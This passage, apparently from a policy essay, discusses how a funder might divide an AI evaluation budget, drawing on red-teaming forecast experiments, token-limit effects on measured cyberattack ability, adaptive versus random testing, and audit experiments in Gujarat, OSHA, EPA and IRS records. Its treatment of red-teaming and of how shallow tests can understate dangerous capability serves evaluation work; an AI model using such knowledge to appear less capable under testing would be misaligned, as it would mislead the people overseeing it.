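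The red-teamer gets between 100 and 1,000 queries from each model, forecasts the worst query that each would produce with the whole budget, and picks the model with the higher forecast. Across 223 settings, this choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the choice was right 79% of the time.

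In one case, Sonnet's queries were better and improved faster as their number grew, but ten times as many queries from Haiku still exposed a more severe failure. A funder who compared only the quality of individual tests would have made the wrong choice.

The improvement from 54% to 63% is modest, about 20 more correct choices out of 223. Many of the settings differ only in sample size, budget or price ratio, so they probably provide less evidence than 223 independent tests would. The 79% figure is more encouraging because a wrong choice does little harm when the options are nearly equal, but a funder can't tell beforehand which cases have a large gap.

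The test also does not count the trial queries against the budget. At a tenfold price difference, 1,000 trial queries from each model cost as much as 11,000 cheap ones, which is more than the experiment's smallest budget of 10,000. A real funder would have to use a much smaller trial or accept that comparing the options could cost more than the work itself. With 100 queries from each, the trial would cost 11% of the smallest budget and about 1% of the largest.

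Later work has mostly improved the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk, then uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to model the risk in the other 70%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives more precise estimates for individual events, which could serve as inputs to the forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model to make forecasts of its worst failures more accurate.

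Forecasting from small samples is still necessary because even large simulations miss very rare events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's simulation of how people use its models. No later work appears to have repeated the test comparing cheap and costly queries, so the evidence for using forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget still comes from one experiment on models from 2024.

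### Testing many models shallowly or a few deeply

Evaluators must also decide how much computing to allow for each attempt at a task. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how strongly this limit affects models' measured ability to carry out cyberattacks.

AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

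A low token limit mainly cuts off long tasks. According to AISI, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. About 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

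The benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind much of the briefing, compared usual budgets with larger ones for six models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
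| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming were small partly because the usual token limits were already high. In medicine, more tokens hardly helped even though the usual limit was tiny. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. Even within computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that a larger budget raised success on a set of hacking tasks but didn't reliably help on a defensive one.

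The gain also depends on whether the model receives feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. In the cyber tests, models also received feedback when they succeeded. This is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for someone following instructions to make a weapon.

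Computing for tests of this depth still costs little compared with £10m. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 short cyber tasks with five attempts each, which at $10 an attempt would cost about $3,550 (£2,700) per model. The funder in the example could easily pay for such tests on every major model from A, B and C.

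If an attempt at a week-long task used a billion tokens, it would cost $1,200 at $60 for every 50 million tokens, and 355 attempts would cost about £330,000. Testing ten models a year this way would take a third of the budget.

Shallow tests of many models then become a real alternative. AISI finds that each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Raising the limit from 25 million to 50 million would therefore add about 5 points, and the extra 25 million tokens would be enough for ten shallow tests of other models at 2.5 million each.

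Those ten shallow tests could do more good if nobody had examined the other models. But if the funder wants to know whether any model has passed a danger threshold, shallow tests can give false reassurance about all of them. If the threshold were a time horizon of 8 hours, a model with a horizon of 14 hours at the higher limit would score about 2 hours at the lower one and appear to be well below the threshold.

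A reasonable compromise is to test every model at several low token limits, and at higher limits where its success rate is still rising. A single low score is a worse guide, because a model can score poorly only because it ran out of tokens. On the cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were underestimates. The newest models should be tested at high limits whatever they score at low ones, since they tend to gain the most from extra tokens. Splitting the same tokens into several short attempts is a poor substitute when a model has to carry out a long task in a computer system, though McFadyen and colleagues found that it worked better for self-contained questions.

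Evaluators can fund some of this depth by cutting unnecessary repetition. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) introduces optstop, a tool that ends a set of trials once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without materially changing the scores. Pilditch notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that the savings depend on the design of the evaluation.

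The plan in those tests was to run each of 200 questions ten times, for 2,000 trials in total. Cutting 97% of the trials leaves about 60, so most questions never ran. That is enough to estimate an average score, but a dangerous ability might show up in only one question. The tool does require more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, but a safety evaluator should probably still run every question at least once before letting the tool end the test.

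### A simulated market for evaluation

Unlike these experiments, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) simulates a market in which developers react to evaluation results. It has six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes scores, a regulator, news media, 51 groups of customers and four types of funder: venture capitalists, companies, governments and foundations. The funders invest in the developers but do not pay for evaluation.

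The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing one month. Developers divide their budgets among stronger models, safety and products. The evaluator publishes the developers' scores on up to 13 benchmarks, customers choose a developer, the regulator may step in, and the funders decide where to invest. AI language models make the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, and simple rules make them in others.

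The experiment varied how much of each benchmark the evaluator kept private. Its five conditions were fully public benchmarks, a mixture, mostly private ones, fully private ones, and a control that changed only the reporting. It measured the gap between a developer's score and how well its model met the needs of the customers who cared about that subject.

When language models made the decisions, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on those for following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The private version of the clinical benchmark gave more weight to general reasoning and less to medical knowledge. Developers had invested heavily in reasoning, so their models scored higher without being more useful to doctors.

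This is weaker evidence about incentives than it first appears, because the change in scoring alone accounted for 93–96% of the effect in the rule-based runs, and the developers' abilities hardly changed on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The main lesson for evaluators is that a private test may measure something slightly different from the public test it replaces. The size of that difference is an assumption of the simulation, and no real benchmark has been shown to differ in this way.

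In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a month, and the regulator commissioned an audit of the company five months later. But the experiment did not vary how many audits the regulator ordered or which companies it chose. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* proposes a study much closer to the funder's problem, in which developers promise to spend a certain amount on safety and the regulator later checks whether they did.

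### From tests to developers

The evidence here supports adaptive allocation within a developer's share of the budget much more strongly than between developers. Once A has its share of the £10m, evaluators can sensibly retest high-impact areas where A's model has failed, and forecasts may help them choose between red-teaming methods. The results on computing budgets cover models from several companies and give some reason to spend more on testing the newest models. But these results measure the models' ability, not how much harm another test would prevent.

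Using Thompson sampling to choose among developers could also do damage. Suppose the funder treats each audit as a trial and uses the harm at stake (60, 30 and 10 units for A, B and C) as the impact scores. After ten clean audits at A, the average draw for its failure rate is 1/12. If nobody has audited C, its average draw is 1/2. Multiplying each draw by the harm at stake gives 5 in both cases, so on average the rule would rate another audit of A no higher than a first audit of C, even though A could do six times as much harm.

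Moving the auditors to C might be right if A would be safe without audits. But if A complies only because it expects an audit, the move would remove the deterrent. Airline scenarios don't have this problem because a scenario stays the same whether or not anyone tests it.

The rule would also penalize openness, because a developer that gave evaluators full access would show more failures, and so attract more tests, than one that withheld it. A funder should therefore set each developer's share by the harm at stake and the need for deterrence, and use adaptive rules mainly to decide what to test within that share.

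### Comparing developers after adaptive tests

Adaptive tests overstate a system's failure rate because they concentrate on its weak points. In the airline records, the same agent failed 22 of 50 trials when the evaluator ran each scenario in turn and 44 of 50 under Thompson sampling with features. If a funder tested system A adaptively and system B in the ordinary way, A could appear twice as unreliable solely because of the testing method.

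Testing both developers adaptively doesn't solve the problem. A model with one serious fault and few others could have almost as high a failure rate as a model that failed everywhere, because the tests would keep returning to that fault.

Estimates for individual scenarios can err in the other direction. Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and the evaluator tests it once and retests it only if it fails. Half the time it passes the first test, and its estimated failure rate is 0%. A quarter of the time it fails and then passes, so the estimate is 50%, and a quarter of the time it fails twice, so the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is 37.5%, below the true 50%, because scenarios that pass early by luck don't get the further tests that would correct their estimates.

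The simplest correction is to choose a share of the tests at random. The funder draws these from a common list, runs the same ones at every developer with the same token limit, and uses only those results for comparisons. Evaluators can spend the rest of the budget wherever they expect to find faults. Developers should not know which tests belong to the random share, or they could prepare for those alone.

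Random tests also check the adaptive rule. If they find serious failures in an area that the rule had stopped testing, the rule dropped that area too early.

The random share has to include a large enough number of tests. If two developers each fail about 20% of the time, 100 random tests of each give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between them. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 490 tests of each.

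A more efficient method uses all the results but gives more weight to tests the evaluator was less likely to run. Suppose an evaluator has 100 scenarios and runs 40 of them: all 20 that look risky and a random quarter of the other 80. Fifteen of the risky ones fail, and so do two of the rest. The raw failure rate is 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. But each failure in the sampled quarter counts as four, so the estimate for the whole list is 15 + 2 × 4 = 23 failures out of 100.

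This works only if every scenario has some chance of being selected and the evaluator records that chance before running the test. Very small chances make the estimate unstable. If the evaluator had run only one in twenty of the less risky scenarios, a single failure among them would have added 20 percentage points to the estimate.

Both corrections suit automated tests, which evaluators can run in the hundreds. They help much less with audits, since £10m buys at most 13 at the AAL-2 level. A few randomly chosen audits can still reveal problems that targeted ones miss, which is one reason tax authorities use random audits. But a few audits are not enough to rank A, B and C.

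## Experiments with audits in other industries

Economists have tested different ways of paying auditors and choosing whom to audit, in experiments with factories in India and students in laboratories. The students and the people running the factories knew about the audits and could change their behaviour in response, unlike the AI agent in the airline records.

### Paying auditors from a central pool

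Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution each time. The rules include safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors for false reports. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory would cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

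Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For two years, 240 factories kept the old system and 233 had a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central pool, which covered the work and a small profit.
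- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, as measured by back-checks, received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

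The engineers also visited some factories under the old system, where auditors were not expecting them. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The engineers found 59% over the limit.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

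These figures imply that the old audits exposed about 35% of the readings over the limit, compared with about 86% for the new ones. For 5.4m rupees, a funder could buy 225 audits at the old price, or 100 at the new price with a fifth of them repeated. If every factory had one violation, the 225 old audits would expose about 79 violations and the 100 new ones about 86. The funder would also have much more reason to believe a favourable report from the new audits.

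The more honest audits led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

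The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator uses its penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against factories less than 1.5 times over it. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer in a country with weak penalties would also have little to fear from one.

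The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some weaker evidence supports accuracy pay, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired again.

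Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to AI companies. Assignment was one of four parts of the Gujarat experiment, so the results don't show that assignment would work without an adequate fee and back-checks.

About 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Central payment might do even less to bring in AI developers where access is voluntary.

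### Back-checking an AI audit

Back-checks work well for pollution because two competent teams that sample the same outlet a few days apart should usually get similar readings. Automated tests are the closest AI equivalent, since a second team can rerun them on the same model with the same token limit. Red-teaming is much harder to check, because if a second team finds three faults that the first missed, the first may have been careless or the second lucky. Paying teams for agreeing could also push them towards standard attacks that the developer has probably already blocked.

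A second auditor can verify only part of an audit of records and practices. They can check whether a document exists or a safety test took place, but the two auditors may honestly disagree about whether the company's response to the test was adequate.

A funder can test AI evaluators by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it, as in the competition that Delaney mentions. This would at least expose evaluators who had barely looked. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the worker reports the change. A pollution regulator could not reasonably put chemicals into a river to test its auditors in this way.

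The small number of back-checks per firm is a harder problem to solve. Factories in the new system submitted reports covering about 490 audit visits a year. If engineers repeated a fifth of those, they made nearly 100 back-checks a year, or about four or five for each audit firm. In the £10m example, if an AI audit costs £400,000, the funder could buy 25 audits without back-checks, or 20 audits and four back-checks. If five firms did the work, at least one would have no back-check, and the others would probably have one each. With so few back-checks, paying firms according to their accuracy would mostly reward luck.

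With so few audits, I would copy the assignment, the flat fee and the back-checks, but leave out the accuracy bonus. The funder could still refuse to rehire a firm if a back-check showed that it had invented results. An accuracy bonus is much more reasonable for automated tests, which produce hundreds of results at little cost.

Random assignment would also need changes. An AI auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. If only two firms can do an audit, random assignment offers little protection against leniency, especially if the developer can offer either firm other work. The funder could restrict such work for a few years after an audit.

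Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects could weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. That risk seems greater in AI evaluation, where the people checking an audit may have previously worked with the auditors.

### Doubling the number of inspections

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on inspections by the regulator's own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments, describes the design. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting factories to receive enough inspections to meet the minimum frequency the rules already required. Each of these factories was due at least one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance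 of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which factories got the extra inspections.

In the experiment described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the inspection rate doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The 2014 working paper version estimates that the average inspection in the group with extra inspections cost a factory about half as much as one in the comparison group. It also reports that the regulator cited more factories for violations but was no more likely to identify extreme polluters.

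The extra inspections did so little because the regulator was already concentrating its ordinary inspections on the factories it suspected most. It inspected half of the factories less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra inspections had little effect. The regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

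The audit reform reduced average pollution without clearly raising the share of readings within the limit, while the extra inspections slightly raised compliance. Because these are different measures, the two experiments don't show which change is the better use of a given sum. The evidence is therefore not quite strong enough to conclude that a funder should improve its audits before buying more of them.

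The inspection experiment gives a reason to doubt rules that require the same number of audits everywhere, such as the annual audits in Illinois SB 315. Uniform audits probably do less harm in AI than in Gujarat, because there are few leading developers and most are worth examining every year. Inspectors' judgement about which company to audit matters less when the only choices are companies A, B and C than it did with 960 factories.

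Judgement could matter much more inside a company, where auditors must choose among many models, safeguards and sets of records. A contract that specifies exactly what to inspect may stop them from following up on what they learn from interviews or odd test results, and it also lets the developer prepare. A funder could fix the number of audit days at each developer but let the auditors decide how to use most of them.

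Some of those days should still go to random checks, for the reasons given in the previous section. If random checks did a third as much good as chosen ones, as in the Gujarat estimate, making a tenth of all checks random would reduce the total benefit by about 7%. The loss would be smaller if the auditors' last few choices were much less promising than their first ones.

The case for discretion also depends on who has it. Gujarat's inspectors mainly used it to pursue suspected heavy polluters. If political officials could direct AI evaluators towards companies they disliked, discretion might work less well than choosing companies at random.

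### Making companies compete to avoid an audit

A regulator can also choose whom to audit by comparing companies with each other. In *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*, Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011) tested two rules that set a company's chance of an audit by comparing its disclosures, or imperfect signals of how hard it tries to comply, with those of other companies. Both rules led to more honest reporting than random audits did.

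In *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, the working paper behind their 2016 journal article, Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) added a decision about how much to pollute. They put 120 students in groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, every student played a company that chose an output between 0 and 40 units and then reported it to a regulator. Output earned the student money but imposed a cost on the whole group, as pollution does. Students paid 0.70 experimental dollars for each unit they reported, which gave them a reason to hide some output.

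A computer audited two of the five companies in every round. In half of the groups it picked them at random. In the others it estimated each company's output, with a random error of up to 17 units either way, and audited the two with the largest gaps between estimated and reported output. Cason and colleagues call this a tournament. A company that had hidden *g* units paid the same fine under both rules if the computer audited it:

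*g*²/40 + 0.70*g*.

Under random audits, the chance of an audit is always 0.4, so hiding slightly more than *g* units raises the expected fine by 0.4(*g*/20 + 0.70) per extra unit. This equals the 0.70 saved when *g* is 21, so a company that cares only about money should hide 21 units. In the tournament, each extra hidden unit also raises the chance of an audit by 1/34, or about 3 percentage points. This makes the company more likely to pay the whole fine, so the best amount to hide falls to about 8.9 units.

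| Result | Random audits | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted units hidden | 21 | 8.9 |
| Units hidden, average over all rounds | 15.0 | 4.3 |
| Units hidden, average over last five rounds | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| Units hidden by audited companies | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Companies hiding anything in a round | About 80% | About 74% |
| Output (predicted to be 30 under both) | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| Group's benefit as a share of the maximum | 61% | 77% |

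The same number of audits reduced the hidden amount by about 70%. Most students still cheated, but by less. Severe cheating, where a student hid at least 90% of output, made up just over a fifth of cases under random audits and was very rare in the tournament.

Each tournament audit also uncovered much less hidden output because there was less to find, even though the tournament picked worse offenders than a random draw from the same group would have. A funder that reset auditors' pay or budgets based on how much each audit found would therefore cut funding for the better system.

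Cason and colleagues also tested publicity. Some groups saw photographs of all their members, and the actual output and fines of those who had been audited. This made no significant difference to output or reporting, which is mild evidence against the idea that reputation can replace penalties in AI. But the students had no customers or investors to lose, so the test is only weak evidence about commercial reputation.

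Collusion is a more serious concern for a tournament than for random audits. If all five companies agreed to hide the same amount, the ranking would depend only on the random errors, and each would again face a 40% chance of an audit. Each could then gain about 4.4 experimental dollars by hiding 21 units, compared with 2.9 by hiding 8.9. But any one of them could do better by hiding less than the others, because that would lower its own chance of an audit.

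The students had some opportunity to collude without an explicit agreement, because the groups stayed the same for 25 rounds and everyone saw the others' reports. There is no sign that they succeeded, since they hid only about half as much as the theory predicts without collusion. However, the experiment did not test collusion directly, and undergraduates in a laboratory are a poor guide to how three AI companies would behave when their executives know each other and can meet whenever they like.

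In a version for AI, evaluators could run the same quick tests on models from developers A, B and C, compare the results with each developer's published claims about its models, and then audit whichever developer had understated the danger most. The funder would probably run the quick tests anyway, so this would cost little extra.

The comparison has to be reasonably accurate. If errors were ten times as large, the formula behind the tournament would predict about 18 hidden units, which is almost as bad as random audits. Measurements of AI models can be very inaccurate. For example, AISI's estimate of the same models' time horizon rose from 2 hours to 14 hours with a higher token limit. Developers could also avoid a gap by making vague claims, so the funder would have to specify which tests developers report and how.

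The companies in the experiment were also identical, but A has six times as much harm at stake as C. Cason and colleagues suggest that regulators could run separate tournaments among similar companies, but three developers are too few to divide into groups. The funder could instead multiply each gap by the harm at stake. A would then get the audit unless its gap was less than half of B's or less than a sixth of C's. If A was almost certain to be audited whatever it reported, it would have little reason to compete, but the audit itself might still deter it.

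Cason and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Oestreich in which some competition over reporting reduces emissions but a high level increases them.

With few companies, a funder could also compare each one with its own past. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a rule that uses participants' records to move them between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines. Behaviour changed less sharply than the theory predicts. In *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015) combined the two approaches by having companies compete to avoid being targeted for future audits.

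With three AI developers, a rule based on past records would be easier to run than a tournament and harder to defeat by colluding. For example, the funder could promise two extra audits to any developer caught making a false claim, and pay for them from its reserve. The rule would have to count only false claims, because counting every fault that evaluators found would give developers another reason to limit access.

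## Records of targeting and price reviews in other regulators

Some regulators have been choosing whom to inspect, or resetting prices, long enough to have records of many thousands of cases. These records show how rules work in ordinary use, over longer periods than most experiments cover. But regulators seldom change a rule in a way that makes its effect easy to isolate, so the conclusions often depend on statistical models.

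### Which workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can visit less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose many of its inspections through a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. It surveyed workplaces in hazardous industries and each year put about 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so software picked a random subset.

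This lottery made it possible to measure the effect of inspections. Without it, an inspection could easily look effective when it wasn't, because a workplace listed after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, whether or not anyone inspects it.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare 6,977 cases in which the lottery selected a workplace with 9,164 in which it did not. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate that each inspection benefits society by about $125,000, or 35 times its cost to OSHA.

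Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors' visits elsewhere.

| Workplaces inspected first | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years earlier (OSHA's rule) | 1.0 |
| Highest injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
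| Largest reduction predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times |

The predictions came from two models. One estimated how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and the other estimated how much an inspection would reduce them. Johnson and colleagues trained both on a random half of the lottery cases, used them to rank the other half, and checked how much inspections had reduced injuries among the highest-ranked workplaces. They repeated this with 250 different splits. Testing on separate cases matters because a model can easily learn chance patterns. The benefits were similar when they trained the models on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to later lists, as OSHA could have done at the time.

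The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, puts the potential reduction at up to 16,000 injured workers over the decade.

The simple four-year rule achieves three-quarters of the extra benefit of the best rule. Conversable Economist attributes this to noise in a single year's injuries. Suppose a workplace averages four serious injuries a year, and the injuries happen independently. It has about a 5% chance of at least eight in any one year, but only about a 0.03% chance of averaging at least eight over four years. A list based on one year will therefore include many workplaces that were just unlucky that year.

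Workplace size probably matters too, since the models predict the number of injuries while OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate. A factory with 1,000 workers and five injuries per 100 workers each year has 50 injuries a year, while one with 50 workers and 12 per 100 has six. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9% at either, it prevents 4.5 a year at the large factory and about 0.5 at the small one. An AI funder could make OSHA's mistake by auditing the developer whose model fails the largest share of tests, even if hardly anybody uses that model.

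Large workplaces may also take longer to inspect. The comparison keeps the number of inspections fixed, so the better rules might have cost more to carry out if they sent inspectors to larger sites.

Ranking workplaces by expected injuries did nearly as well as ranking them by how much an inspection would help. This result is encouraging for a funder that can estimate the harm at stake but not how much additional spending would reduce it. Relying on it in AI would be unwise, however, because one developer's faults may be far harder to find than another's.

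### How solid is the 9%?

The lottery decided which workplaces OSHA planned to inspect, but after four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected workplaces and 28% of the others. Selection reduced serious injuries by only about 3.5%. The 9% is the estimated effect of an actual inspection, after adjusting for the mismatch between selection and inspection.

The research team's originally planned analysis gave a smaller estimate. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, over a slightly shorter period. It calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" because it narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimate is probably too low because it is not adjusted for inspections in the comparison group. Even 0.8 fewer injuries,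 at the researchers' figure of about $53,500 each, would be worth about 12 times the $3,400 cost of an inspection.

In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) report that a separate trial of 2,520 worksites for the US Department of Labor found no statistically significant effect. They warn that this doesn't mean enforcement did nothing, only that any effect was unlikely to be larger than their margins of error allow. If injuries varied about as much there as in the larger study, the trial's margin of error would have been around 8 percentage points either way, far too wide to detect a 3.5% effect.

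All the results also depend on employers' own injury reports. An inspected company might keep better records, which would make inspections look less effective, or hide injuries to avoid another visit, which would make inspections look more effective. When Johnson and colleagues left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the effect of selection rose slightly, to 4.0%.

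### Workplaces that were not inspected

A new targeting rule might change behaviour at workplaces that inspectors never visit. If companies with long records of injuries knew they would be inspected, they might improve in advance, while others might relax.

Johnson and colleagues looked for such a reaction near the cutoffs for the two lists. A workplace just above the primary cutoff was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. But among workplaces that OSHA did not select, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below. Reported injury rates also did not bunch just under the cutoff, as they would have if companies had adjusted their figures to stay off the list. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) studied the same cutoff and also found no sign of such adjustment.

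This is weak evidence that companies ignore the threat of inspection. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so managers just above it could hardly have known that they were more likely to be inspected. The margins of error were also 6% to 12% either way, so a modest reaction could have gone undetected. An AI developer that had read a published audit rule, by contrast, could tell whether it was more likely to be audited.

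OSHA's newer criteria do more to address misreporting. According to ISHN's *OSHA updates inspection program for workplaces with highest injury, illness rates* (2025), the agency may select workplaces with high or rising injury rates, workplaces with rates far below their industry's average, and workplaces that fail to file the required form. An AI funder could similarly investigate a developer that reported implausibly few failures or refused to share results. That would reduce the advantage adaptive testing gives developers who withhold access.

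### Harsher treatment for repeat offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies much more openly on threats. It escalates its enforcement of air-pollution rules against repeat offenders, who face high fines and designation as "high priority violators".

Escalating fines can prevent repeat violations while charging plants less. Suppose that a plant's first violation comes without warning, and the same fault will cause another next year unless the plant spends £4m on a repair. A flat fine of just over £4m per violation makes the repair worthwhile, but every plant still pays it once, for the first violation. If the regulator charges £0.5m for a first violation and just over £4m for a second, plants still make the repair, and each pays only £0.5m in fines. A flat fine of £0.25m would also collect £0.5m from each plant, but each would commit two violations, because none would spend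 £4m to avoid a £0.25m fine.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimate how much escalation matters in practice. They modeled how each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, given the fines and scrutiny it may face later, and allowed these costs to differ among plants. The sample was 107,705 factories, according to a summary by Figueiredo. In the model, removing escalation while keeping total fines the same would increase pollution damage by 164%. Fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage at its current level.

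These figures are calculated for a system that nobody has tried. No regulator turned off escalation for a random group of plants, so the figures depend on how accurately the model describes the way managers weigh future penalties. If managers think less far ahead than the model assumes, a large fine for a second violation would influence them less than it predicts. The results also compare escalation only with a system that ignores a plant's past, so they don't show that the EPA's particular fines are the best ones.

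Escalation would be useful to an AI funder because it keeps most audits and penalties in reserve. The two extra audits suggested earlier for a developer caught making a false claim would fit a small budget as long as few developers offend. But the same leniency would be dangerous for a first violation that could cause a catastrophe. The EPA can tolerate a small release of pollution while it waits to see whether the plant repairs the cause, but an AI regulator could not wait like this after the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

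### Tax audits that must also measure the problem

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits people to recover unpaid tax, which favours choosing the most suspicious returns. It also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall, which is much easier with a random sample. It runs separate programmes for the two purposes, including around 15,000 random research audits a year.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much goes unpaid across the population. They took the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated those taxpayers as the whole population. Each year, a selection rule chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 pieces of information from each. The rule received audit results a year late, so it had nothing to learn from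 in the first two years and picked returns at random. They ran every rule 20 times on different subsets of the data.

| Rule | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread of estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with a random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
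| Weighted lottery, version 1 | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
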